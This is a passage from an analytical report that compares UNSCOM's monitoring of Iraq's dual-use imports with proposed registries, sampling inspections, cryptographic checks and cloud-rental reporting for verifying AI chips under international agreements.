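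An office for AI chips could avoid part of this problem by starting its record at the factory. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests adding a physical identifier to each chip during production and requiring producers, sellers and resellers to report every transfer to an international chip registry. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also proposes registering each chip at manufacture, then recording its owner, location and declared purpose. If nobody reported the next sale, the registry would still have the chip's serial number and last known holder.

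Belfield would make the last known holder of a chip responsible if it disappears, which would give each company in the chain a reason to find out who it is selling to. He thinks a basic registry could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. That would be quick to set up, but it would initially leave out the small resellers who handle many of the riskier sales.

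The Iraqi system also required a separate report from the buyer's side. For such a report to be useful with chips, the importer should scan the serial numbers itself when the servers arrive, without first seeing the exporter's list, so that it can't just copy them. Suppose the exporter reports 4,000 serial numbers and the data centre reports 3,960. The office then knows which 40 chips to ask about and which company last had them.

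Unlike Resolution 1051, the MIRI draft would require governments to get approval for transfers as well as report them. They would have to give 14 days' notice of any transfer, even within one country. For an international transfer, both governments would arrange the route and the receipt with the treaty's technical body, and inspectors could watch the move. Requiring approval would let the technical body stop a suspicious shipment, which the joint unit could not do, but it would also draw the body into disputes over individual sales. The draft tries to limit these disputes by presuming that sales between members should go ahead.

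UNSCOM's inspectors confirmed many arrivals in person. The 4,000 chips would fill 500 eight-chip servers, so a visit is feasible. The office could also require each chip to pass an electronic identity check soon after delivery. A chip cannot do this until someone installs it, so the office has to set a deadline. Honest companies waiting for a power connection will miss the deadline if it is too short, but if it is too long, a smuggler will have months before anyone asks where the chips are.

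### Recording moves and retirements

Once it has these records, the office can calculate how many chips should be at the site at the end of the year:

$$\text{expected} = \text{opening} + \text{received} - \text{transferred} - \text{retired}$$

$$8{,}000 + 4{,}000 - 200 - 300 = 11{,}500$$

This check applies UNSCOM's material balance to one building. The office needs the 11,500 serial numbers as well as the total, because an operator could replace a stolen chip with an older one without changing the total.

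The 200 transferred chips are fairly easy to check because they should appear as arrivals at the other data centre. A chip office might ask for less notice than the 30 days Iraq had to give, or exempt moves within one building, so that technicians can rearrange servers without filling in a form each time.

The 300 retirements need more attention because the data centre's operator could have sold 300 working chips and reported them as scrap, and the equation would still balance. Iraq once did something similar when it overstated the number of missiles it had destroyed to hide what it had done with the rest. The MIRI draft therefore counts a broken chip as a working one until officials have supervised its destruction and issued a certificate, and it bans the resale of parts without permission. At the 2025 price, 300 new H100s would cost about $9 million, so supervising their destruction would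 be worth some effort.

Inspectors should also ask why the number is so high. At the American supercomputing centre's replacement rate, a site this size would lose only about 50 chips a year to breakdowns. The operator may have an innocent explanation, such as replacing an old model, but then most of the 300 chips should be of that model.

### How many chips to check

Nobody needs to examine all 11,500 chips to find out whether a large number are missing. Let $f$ be the fraction of listed chips that are missing. If an inspector picks one serial number at random and looks for that chip, the chance that it is there is $1-f$. The chance that $n$ such checks all succeed is $(1-f)^n$, so the chance of finding at least one gap is

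$$P = 1-(1-f)^n.$$

Solving for the number of checks gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-P)}{\ln(1-f)}.$$

If 5 per cent of the chips (575) are missing, inspectors need 59 checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap. If 1 per cent (115) are missing, they need 299. Finding a single missing chip with the same confidence would take 10,925 checks, nearly the whole site. Sampling suits this task because one stolen chip is of little use for training a large model.

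The formula treats each check as a fresh draw from the whole list. Real inspectors would not check the same chip twice, which makes their chances very slightly better. Its other assumptions matter more:

- The inspectors choose at random, and the operator does not learn the choice in time to fill the gaps. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends short-notice inspections at random times for this reason.
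- An inspector always recognises a gap. If inspectors notice only half of them, a 5 per cent loss is as hard to find as a 2.5 per cent loss, and they need 119 checks.
- They pick chips one at a time. A thief would probably take whole servers, so checking all eight chips in one server gives little more information than checking one. Inspectors who sample by server should visit 59 servers, not eight.
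- The list is up to date. A chip that a technician sent for repair yesterday looks the same as a stolen one until someone finds the paperwork.

A site missing 5 per cent of its chips would pass a 59-chip inspection about one time in twenty, and a site missing 1 per cent would pass more than half the time. A clean result therefore does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that every chip is present. When inspectors find a chip missing, they know only that at least one is gone, and they would have to check many more to learn how many.

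*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, applies the same formula to the whole world. It assumes one million exported chips and calculates that about 229 random checks would give a 90 per cent chance of detecting the loss of 10,000. Achieving that confidence in every six-month period would take roughly 460 checks a year. If the stock grew to ten million and 10,000 missing chips remained the concern, BIS would need about 5,000 checks a year.

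With a worldwide sample, the data centre in the example would get about five of the 460 checks each year, which would give inspectors only about a one-in-four chance of noticing that 575 chips were gone. The office has to decide whether it is trying to detect a large combined loss across all sites or to check that each operator has the chips on its list. It could do some of both by sampling lightly everywhere and heavily at sites with incomplete records or unusual numbers of retired chips, as UNSCOM did when it graded its sites.

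### Testing a chip that is switched on

This assumes that an inspector who reads the right serial number has found the right chip. If the operator fills its racks with dummies carrying copied stickers, as prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case, an inspector could check all 11,500 labels and find nothing wrong.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first, then confirming the result with a cryptographic test of a chip that is switched on. They note that the cryptographic test takes more time and equipment. It uses the same secret key in the chip's hardware as the location checks do. The inspector sends the chip a new random number and compares its reply with the manufacturer's records. A dummy chip cannot answer, and a recording of an old reply fails because the number is new.

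The inspector also has to make sure that the reply comes from the machine in the rack. A dummy with a network cable could pass the question to the real chip in another country and return its answer. Cutting the server's outside connection during the test or timing the reply closely would prevent this. A harder problem is that someone might extract the chip's secret key and use another machine to imitate the chip from anywhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies key extraction as the main security issue for remote location checks.

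If the chips can be made to respond reliably, the office could query all 11,500 every day over the internet. It would then use physical samples mostly to check that the electronic system was working and that nobody had copied the keys. Like an UNSCOM tag on a fermenter, though, the query identifies the chip without showing what its owner uses it for.

### Checking without a visit

Avellar and Grunewald rate several ways to confirm where chips are. The table gives their ratings and adds the closest practice in Iraq.

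| Method | Effectiveness | Access needed | Closest practice in Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Not invasive | Reading contracts and shipping files |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Visits by resident inspectors |
| Fixed video cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setting up | Cameras at missile plants |
| Video walkthrough, directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | None |
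| Random return of chips | High | Relatively invasive | Sampling of tagged missiles |
| Location by signal delay | High | Not invasive | None |

The ratings are the researchers' own judgements and are not based on field tests. A "high" rating is supposed to mean that even a well-funded, state-backed group would find the method difficult to evade. That seems generous for signal delay, given the known ways to defeat it.

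Under random return, BIS would pick serial numbers from a chip registry and tell the owners to post those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would inspect each chip and send it back, and BIS could lend the owner a spare in the meantime. CNAS proposed a similar programme in 2023, with a new selection every two weeks. Data centres already remove and replace faulty chips, so the extra work should be small.

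UNSCOM did something similar when it sampled Iraq's tagged missiles, but it gave ten days' notice. The notice did little harm because UNSCOM was looking for alterations, which a broken tag was supposed to reveal. Chip inspectors would instead be checking whether the chips are still in the country. Ten days would be enough to fly them back from almost anywhere, so the method depends on the short deadline. The courier's receipt also matters because it records where the package was sent from.

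A chip that arrives on time may still have come from a warehouse across town or another customer's servers, rather than from its data centre. However, inspectors can test it on their own equipment, where the operator cannot interfere. The trade offices would need secure storage and trained staff, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

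Video is cheaper than a visit but easier to fake, especially now that AI can generate live video of a data centre that does not exist. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the auditor make unpredictable requests during a walkthrough, such as asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code. They would also place each fixed camera in view of another, which would record anyone tampering with it. UNSCOM took a similar precaution when it put a camera beside every air sampler.

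### Finding chips that nobody declared

Suppose the data centre also has 1,000 chips that it bought through a trader, and neither side reported the sale. These chips are not among the 11,500 on the list, so inspectors who sample from the list have no chance of choosing one, even if they check every entry.

The IAEA distinguishes between checking that a declaration is "correct" and checking that it is "complete", and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adapts this distinction. The agency learned the difference in Iraq. Before the Gulf War it concentrated on routine inspections of declared facilities, which contributed to its failure to notice Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. It later began to consider a wider range of information about each country.

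Inspectors can partly check that the registry is complete by picking machines on the data centre floor and looking them up in it. If the 1,000 extra chips are mixed in with the others, they make up 8 per cent of the 12,500 in the building, and 36 random picks would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. This check would miss chips kept in a different building, where a careful operator would put them.

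A factory registry would help more. The office could take every chip manufacturers had made, subtract those with a certificate of destruction and those owners had declared, and get a list of missing serial numbers with the last holder of each. UNSCOM had no such list. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues that "ghost chips" from an unregistered factory are unlikely, at least near the leading edge, because such factories are so hard to build.

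The list of missing chips could be long. Epoch AI, a research group, collected allegations of diverted or missing chips and counted almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. That is about a quarter of the computing power that China is thought to have imported legally or made itself. Courts have not tested most of the allegations, and the real total could be higher or lower. A registry that began now would start with these chips already missing, and factory records for new chips would not help find them.

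Inspectors also cannot tell from serial numbers where the chips are. Scher and colleagues list ways of finding undeclared data centres, including satellite images, electricity records, interviews with technicians and protection for whistleblowers. They expect satellite images to work well for groups of 10,000 chips or more, to help somewhat at 1,000 and not to help at 100. One H100 uses about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, so a hundred of them could run in an ordinary commercial building without attracting attention.

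Small sites matter more if companies can split the training of one model across them. Harack, Trager and colleagues assume in *Verification for International AI Governance* that this will become practical with little loss of efficiency. Scher and Thiergart cite this possibility as one reason to focus on tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres.

Inspectors need to be able to enter buildings they suspect, and UNSCOM could choose sites anywhere in Iraq. The MIRI draft allows up to 20 "challenge inspections" a year in each country, with access within 24 hours, but each one needs the consent of every member of the treaty's Executive Council. At first the only members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The inspected country would also have to approve the inspectors. Iraq caused a crisis in 1997 by refusing to accept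 Americans, which this draft would have allowed it to do. The two great powers may not sign without these limits, but the limits make the draft weakest on inspections of suspected sites, which a treaty between rivals needs most.

### What the proposals take from Iraq

Few of these ideas come directly from UNSCOM. Avellar and Grunewald cite its cameras at missile engine test stands, alongside the IAEA's, as an example of remote monitoring. They don't cite UNSCOM for their random returns and on-site checks, though these resemble its work. The MIRI draft mentions UNSCOM as a precedent for using force against a country that breaks the rules, but bases its chip provisions on Cold War missile treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the IAEA. Belfield's models are the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA. The factory registries in the other proposals resemble the joint unit's database,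 but they track each chip from manufacture, whereas the joint unit learned of an item only when someone agreed to sell it.

The MIRI draft comes closest to Resolution 1051's double notification because it requires both governments to report a cross-border transfer. Most of the registry proposals rely mainly on reports from the companies that make and sell chips. That is a sensible place to start when a few large firms dominate the trade, but a seller who takes part in a diversion can file a consistent report. A separate count by the recipient would catch some of these cases and need little technology beyond a barcode scanner.

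### Cost

CNAS estimated in 2023 that a full programme of random returns would cost about $11 million a year. Most of that would pay for 33 staff, three in a central office and one in each of 30 trade offices around the world. Each check would add about $200, so going from 500 checks a year to 5,000 would raise the total by less than $1 million. A pilot that used BIS's existing inspectors could cost under $1 million. UNSCOM's yearly budget was about three times the cost of the full programme.

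At $200 each, the 299 checks needed to detect a 1 per cent loss at the example site would cost about $60,000, roughly the price of two H100s. Time might be a bigger constraint than money. CNAS allows about ten minutes of staff time for each chip that arrives by post. If an on-site check took as long, 59 checks would take about ten hours and 299 would take about fifty.

The CNAS estimate leaves out visits to data centres and the search for undeclared chips, which are probably the most expensive parts. Physical follow-up strained UNSCOM's staff even with seven transactions a month. BIS made only about 1,000 end-use checks in 2021 across all controlled products. CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* reports that the bureau had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million, well below the administration's latest request. Avellar and Grunewald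 propose that private auditors do much of the work, but the US government has not yet created a system to accredit them. An auditor paid by the exporter would also have some reason to be less thorough.

### Who should hold the records

A complete chip registry would reveal how much computing power every AI company has, where it is and how fast it is growing. Competitors would value that information, as would foreign intelligence services, particularly if the registry included military data centres. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off and consider it the central political challenge for some AI agreements. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests limiting the registry to certain chips or to large quantities, which would protect individuals but do little for companies and armies.

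Like Resolution 1051, the MIRI draft has rules to protect commercial secrets, but its technical body would have to give the United States and China everything it received, unfiltered. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to insist on making their own assessments. They are probably right, but a company in a third country would then have to accept that the governments of its largest competitors could see its inventory.

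The locations are also sensitive because a government that filed an accurate register would be giving its rivals a list of targets. The draft gathers chips into declared facilities partly because they would be easier to disable there if a government broke the agreement, and it allows military attacks on AI hardware as a last resort.

BIS could start sooner than any international body, since it already receives export filings and has legal power over the sellers. CNAS would have BIS run the registry, as would Avellar and Grunewald. But an importing government might not want an American agency to hold a full inventory of its data centres, and it would get nothing comparable in return. It might be more willing to trust an office that both sides helped to run.

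Such an office would need only serial numbers, holders, sites and dates to match two notices and calculate the expected stock. Companies could keep prices and contracts on file in case of an investigation, as Iraq did at its monitoring directorate. The office could promise to keep the full lists to itself and tell governments only about discrepancies it had failed to resolve. To make that promise believable, it would need to employ its own inspectors and buy its own equipment. UNSCOM borrowed both, and could not prevent the Americans from using its camera network to spy on Iraq.

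## Where AI chips differ from Iraq's dual-use imports

Inspectors could count the chips in the 8,000-chip example because the importing country had agreed to let them in. Iraq had lost a war, and its obligations under Chapter VII of the UN Charter did not depend on its consent. Nobody has the power to impose such obligations on the United States or China, which lead AI development.

### Consent and the veto

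A resolution like 1051 needs nine of the Security Council's fifteen votes and no vote against from a permanent member. The United States and China are both permanent members, so the Council could not impose inspections on either. It could impose them on another importer, such as Malaysia, but only if neither the United States nor China vetoed the resolution. China might object because Chinese companies rent a good deal of computing power in Southeast Asia.

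Suppose China and the United States both voted for an AI version of Resolution 1051 that covered their own chips. If inspectors reported a hidden Chinese data centre to the Council, China could veto any response, and the United States could do the same if the data centre were American. Either could also keep the system going, even if every other member wanted it to end, because a resolution with no time limit, like 1051, lasts until the Council votes to end it. The objection is right about the Council, so inspectors would need to get access another way.

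The United States can make access to data centres a condition of selling them chips, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already does with the foreign data centres it approves. A company that wants next year's chips has a reason to honour that condition. The United States can also put pressure on the host country. In its November 2026 rule, BIS warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export control system.

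Conditions of sale can secure inspections only while the buyer wants the chips. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, noted in May that Beijing was pushing Chinese companies towards domestic chips and had responded coolly to the offer of Nvidia's H200s. A month later Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reported that Huawei and Cambricon were set to dominate China's market for AI servers. China can also retaliate. When Washington extended its export controls to more Chinese-owned subsidiaries in 2025, Beijing restricted exports of rare earths until the two sides agreed a one-year truce. Conditions of sale are therefore a reasonable basis for inspections in Malaysia or the Gulf, but a poor one in China. They also don't open American data centres to outside inspectors.

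Rivals have accepted inspectors when each side could send its own. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes this arrangement and asks how common it was. They worked from an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, dating from 1959 to 2015, at a two-day research event in April 2026. They sorted the mechanisms by whether member states, a new organisation created by the treaty, or an existing organisation did the inspecting.

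In treaties between two countries, the members inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Treaties with more members used an organisation's inspectors 47 per cent of the time, about ten times the rate for two-country treaties. The organisations also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. All ten clauses forbidding interference with satellites and other national surveillance, and all seven bans on concealment, were in two-country treaties.

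These figures cover only what negotiators agreed to when talks succeeded, and they don't measure whether inspectors caught anyone. But states consented to these treaties, so in that respect the treaties are a better guide to an AI agreement than Iraq is. An American–Chinese deal would probably start with mutual inspections, and one with more countries would need its own office.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation that would constantly monitor data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, and inspect sites when something looked wrong. Unusual computing activity would trigger some inspections automatically, because countries have tended not to demand formal inspections of violators with powerful patrons. These inspections would not need political approval when suspicion arose, although governments would have to accept the automatic trigger when they joined.

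Whether the United States and China would join a monitoring agreement depends on what they expect from AI. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a deal in which the two countries declare large training runs in advance. Both might want this warning if each expects the other to keep developing AI and neither thinks a small lead would last. If one side believes that getting ahead would give it a permanent advantage, it has no reason to reveal how far ahead it is.

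Inspectors would also learn things unrelated to the inspection. A rival could use records of chip use to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power. Daley describes a loop in which a government restricts access because it fears spying, the restrictions leave more doubt, and the doubt leads to demands for more access. American and Soviet negotiators had a similar problem in early 1963, when Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests and Washington wanted seven. They failed to agree, and that year's treaty did not cover underground tests, which most needed inspectors.

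Consent is the largest difference from Iraq, and better technology will not remove it. The difference may matter less for counting chips than for inspecting what they do, because a count reveals less.

### Chips made at home

Iraq depended on foreign suppliers for much of its equipment, whereas China makes AI chips of its own. If those chips never cross a border, neither an importer nor an exporter will report them.

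Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, made 800,000 of them in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia sold 4.5 million in 2025, and Epoch expects it to sell 5.9 million in 2026. The gap in computing power is much wider because Nvidia's chips are faster. Huawei's projected 2026 output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's roughly 23 million. These figures exclude Cambricon and other Chinese makers.

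Import records would therefore cover most of the computing power Nvidia sells to other countries, but they would miss a large part of China's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's output for 2026 alone equals nearly a third of that.

Records of imported parts would fill some of the gap, just as reports of corrosion-resistant alloys helped UNSCOM track Iraqi workshops. An AI chip needs logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, and memory to feed them data. The best chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory dies. Epoch estimates that about 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. However, smuggled memory goes unreported, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then had only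 Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

Inspectors at Chinese factories could count chips as they were made, but they would need something like UNSCOM's check points at Iraqi missile plants. The plants that make logic dies are an obvious place to count, but they would give only a loose upper limit on the number of AI chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC, Huawei's main manufacturer, would be able to process 60,000 advanced silicon wafers a month in 2026. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Huawei's AI chips, it would make tens of millions of dies a year, far more than Huawei has the memory to use. High-bandwidth memory is scarcer, but half of Huawei's chips this year use a slower, more common kind of memory.

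The packaging plants, where workers join the dies and memory into a finished chip, would probably be the best place to count chips. Inspectors could record each chip's serial number as it left and compare the total with the number of dies that had gone in. They would also learn what share of SMIC's dies work, which China would be reluctant to reveal. And they would need a complete list of plants, which may be hard to get because Huawei is building its own.

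China would presumably demand the same access to factories that supply American companies. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips. TSMC is Taiwanese and China claims Taiwan, so negotiating Chinese inspections there would be very awkward. An office with its own staff might be easier for everyone to accept.

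### Judging a whole country

Roughly once a year, the IAEA checks whether everything it knows about a country's nuclear programme is consistent, rather than relying on any single count. In this "state evaluation", it compares what the government reports, what inspectors find, and what it learns elsewhere, for example from news reports or other governments.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 tools that the agency uses for this and looked for an equivalent of each in AI. The assessment asked how complex a tool would be to build, whether it needed international cooperation, who would want it, and how soon it could start. Krawec discusses three tools in detail:

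- The agency's open-source database automatically collects news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts, which analysts then check. Krawec rates an AI version as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission.
- Under the voluntary reporting scheme, governments tell the agency more than they have to, such as extra trade data. AI developers could do something similar, and Krawec rates this as moderately feasible because it depends on their goodwill.
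- A physical inventory listing is an itemised account of all the nuclear material at a facility. For a data centre, it would list the chips and other hardware. Krawec gives this a low rating, because it needs a central body with the power to demand it.

These ratings are one researcher's judgements, not trial results. Inventories rate low because there is no authority to require them, not because counting is difficult. BIS already gets such lists from the foreign data centres it approves.

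State evaluation matters most for chips that have left no record. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An analyst who counted only lawful imports and factory output would miss all of them. ChinaTalk worked backwards from how much computing China's AI industry seemed to need, and its answer nearly matched a colleague's supply-side estimate, though the two had not shared their numbers beforehand. ChinaTalk acknowledges that both could still be wrong by similar amounts. A large gap between two such estimates would give inspectors a reason to look for missing chips, but it would not show which building to visit.

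### What the chips are doing

Even a perfect count of chips does not show whether anyone is using them to train a forbidden model. Andersson Sundén and colleagues consider this harder than chemical weapons inspection, because sarin has no civilian use while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. That is true of sarin, but most of what UNSCOM monitored had civilian uses. A fermenter in a vaccine factory raised the same problem, and inspectors dealt with it by checking records, samples and output. Inspectors of AI chips would need an account of what the chips computed.

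Under what Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting", the data centre logs what its chips do and a verifier checks the log. The operator then has to show that too little unexplained chip time remains for a forbidden training run.

The example site shows how complete the log would have to be. Suppose its 11,500 chips are H100s, running at half speed as in the MIRI calculation, so that each does about $10^{15}$ calculations a second. Reaching the MIRI draft's limit of $10^{24}$ calculations would take

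$$\frac{10^{24}}{10^{15}} = 10^{9}\ \text{chip-seconds} \approx 278{,}000\ \text{chip-hours}.$$

The whole site could complete a banned training run in about a day. Over 90 days it has nearly 25 million chip-hours, and the run would use only 1.1 per cent of them. An operator who could account for 98 per cent of the chip-hours would still have enough left for the banned run. If the limit on training were higher, inspectors could tolerate larger gaps.

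The operator could also invent log entries. To test for this, a verifier could pick some of the recorded work, run it again and see whether the results match. The verifier would need the code, the data and a saved copy of the model, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing the test in a data centre that both sides trust, which they admit would be difficult.

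Inspectors could get some evidence of how chips are being used without seeing the code, because power use and network traffic differ between training a model and answering users' questions. MIRI's *Summary* explains that inspectors could learn these patterns from sample workloads. But a determined cheater could try to disguise one kind of work as the other.

Limiting the connections between chips looks more promising. Chips that train a large model together exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a chip answering a question mostly sends out text. Inspectors could let chips communicate freely within groups of 128 but allow each group only a low-bandwidth connection to the outside. The groups could still serve users but could not efficiently join a large training run. This resembles a check point, and inspectors could examine the cabling without reading anyone's code. The limit would suit only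 sites that have no permitted training to do.

Engineers might eventually build the checks into the hardware. Scher and Thiergart think one design, a secure processor attached to each chip, could be ready for existing chips in under two years. The UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted experts about hardware checks between rival states. The most optimistic expected the checks to take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought they were impossible.

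A model's capabilities also depend on more than its training. Daley points out that developers can get new abilities from an existing model by giving it more computing power when it answers, and that better methods let them train a stronger model with the same number of calculations. A training limit would therefore need regular revision, and inspectors might eventually have to account for all large-scale use. Inspecting how chips are used is possible, but the methods are much less developed than those for counting chips. It also requires more from the inspected country, which makes consent harder to get.

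### Computing rented from abroad

AI chips can be rented and used remotely, which was not possible with the dual-use goods Iraq bought. Iraq had to import a fermenter, or at least send people to one, before it could grow anything.

Tan collected several cases of Chinese companies renting chips abroad. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 chips, and Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. All of this was legal at the time. Tan considers INF Tech's chips enough to adapt a leading model but far too few to train a new one. However, even at the speed of H100s, they would reach the MIRI draft's training limit in about five days.

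The amount of US compute that China rents through the cloud is very uncertain. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) added up press reports of rentals to get a lower estimate of about 670,000 H100-equivalents. King got an upper estimate of about 9 million by starting with the roughly 20 million sold from 2022 to 2025 and subtracting those that leading American laboratories use and those whose owners do not rent them out. King thinks the lower estimate is closer to the truth, but even that figure is about three-quarters of Huawei's output for 2026.

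The November 2026 rule now requires licences for much of this business, and a deal the size of Tencent's is far above its threshold. The rule covers data centres overseas, but according to Tan, sales to companies operating inside the United States are not exports that BIS governs, even if they have a foreign parent. A Chinese customer could therefore use an American data centre instead, unless Congress passes a bill treating remote access as an export.

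To monitor rentals as the joint unit monitored shipments, an office would need cloud providers' records of who each customer was, who ultimately owned it, how many chips it used, where, and for how long. The office would also have to combine records from different providers, because no single provider would see the total if a customer split its work among several data centres and rented through shell companies.

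The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a procedure close to Resolution 1051's double notification. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud provider would check that notification before supplying the computing power. If a large job started without a matching notice, the office receiving the notices would have reason to investigate.

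Relatively few companies would have to report. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, many leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, get almost all their computing from big cloud companies and other providers. But Google both owns chips and develops models, so the two records for its own training would come from the same company. The office would need inspections there, as it would for any government that ran its own data centres.

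Import records are no help with the objection about rented chips, but inspectors could answer much of it with cloud records. Those records might also be easier to get than access to a data centre, since providers already have to know whom to bill. Inspectors would still depend on the provider's honesty and on cooperation from the country where the chips are.

### Scale and speed

The joint unit handled about seven transactions a month, whereas Nvidia is expected to sell about 16,000 chips a day in 2026. The table compares the two cases, using chip estimates from Epoch AI, King and the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

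| | Iraq in the 1990s | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Flow | about 125 reported transactions in 18 months | 5.9 million from Nvidia in 2026 |
| Stock | about 2,200 tagged dual-use items | about 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 |
| Makers | more than 200 foreign suppliers of major items before 1991 | one company makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips |
| Identity | tags that inspectors attached | serial number and built-in key |

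Buyers order chips in bulk, so there are far fewer orders to track than chips. If the average order were 1,000 chips, which is only a guess, Nvidia's sales would produce about 490 orders a month. That is seventy times the joint unit's load, but software can match most of the forms. Visits are a more serious limit. An inspectorate of the necessary size would have a precedent, though, since the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues.

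Chips are also easier to follow than Iraq's goods, partly because each one already has an identity and partly because they are used on a large scale. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a building with a large power supply, whereas Iraq could grow aflatoxin in small glass jars. King attributes about 80 per cent of the world's advanced AI computing power to the main American cloud companies, so inspectors could cover most of it by dealing with a few owners.

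The rapid growth in the number of chips is harder to manage. If Epoch's forecast is right, Nvidia alone will ship more computing power in 2026 than all the major American makers sold in the previous four years. An inventory taken at the start of 2026 would then cover less than half the stock by the end of the year, even if nobody retired any chips. An office that took as long over its opening inventory as UNSCOM did over its biological baselines would never catch up. To keep up, it would have to register new chips at the factory first and then work back through the old ones.

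AI chips also change quickly, with a new Nvidia generation about every two years. Nvidia began shipping the H100 in 2022, has since introduced two newer generations, and expects to ship a third in 2028. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast this pace with the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspection procedures from 1997 still largely work.

They also doubt that an inspectorate could keep its experts. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. UNSCOM had similar trouble finding missile experts. An office that only counted chips could avoid much of this problem by training technicians. But judging whether a log described a forbidden training run would require some of the people AI companies most want to hire.
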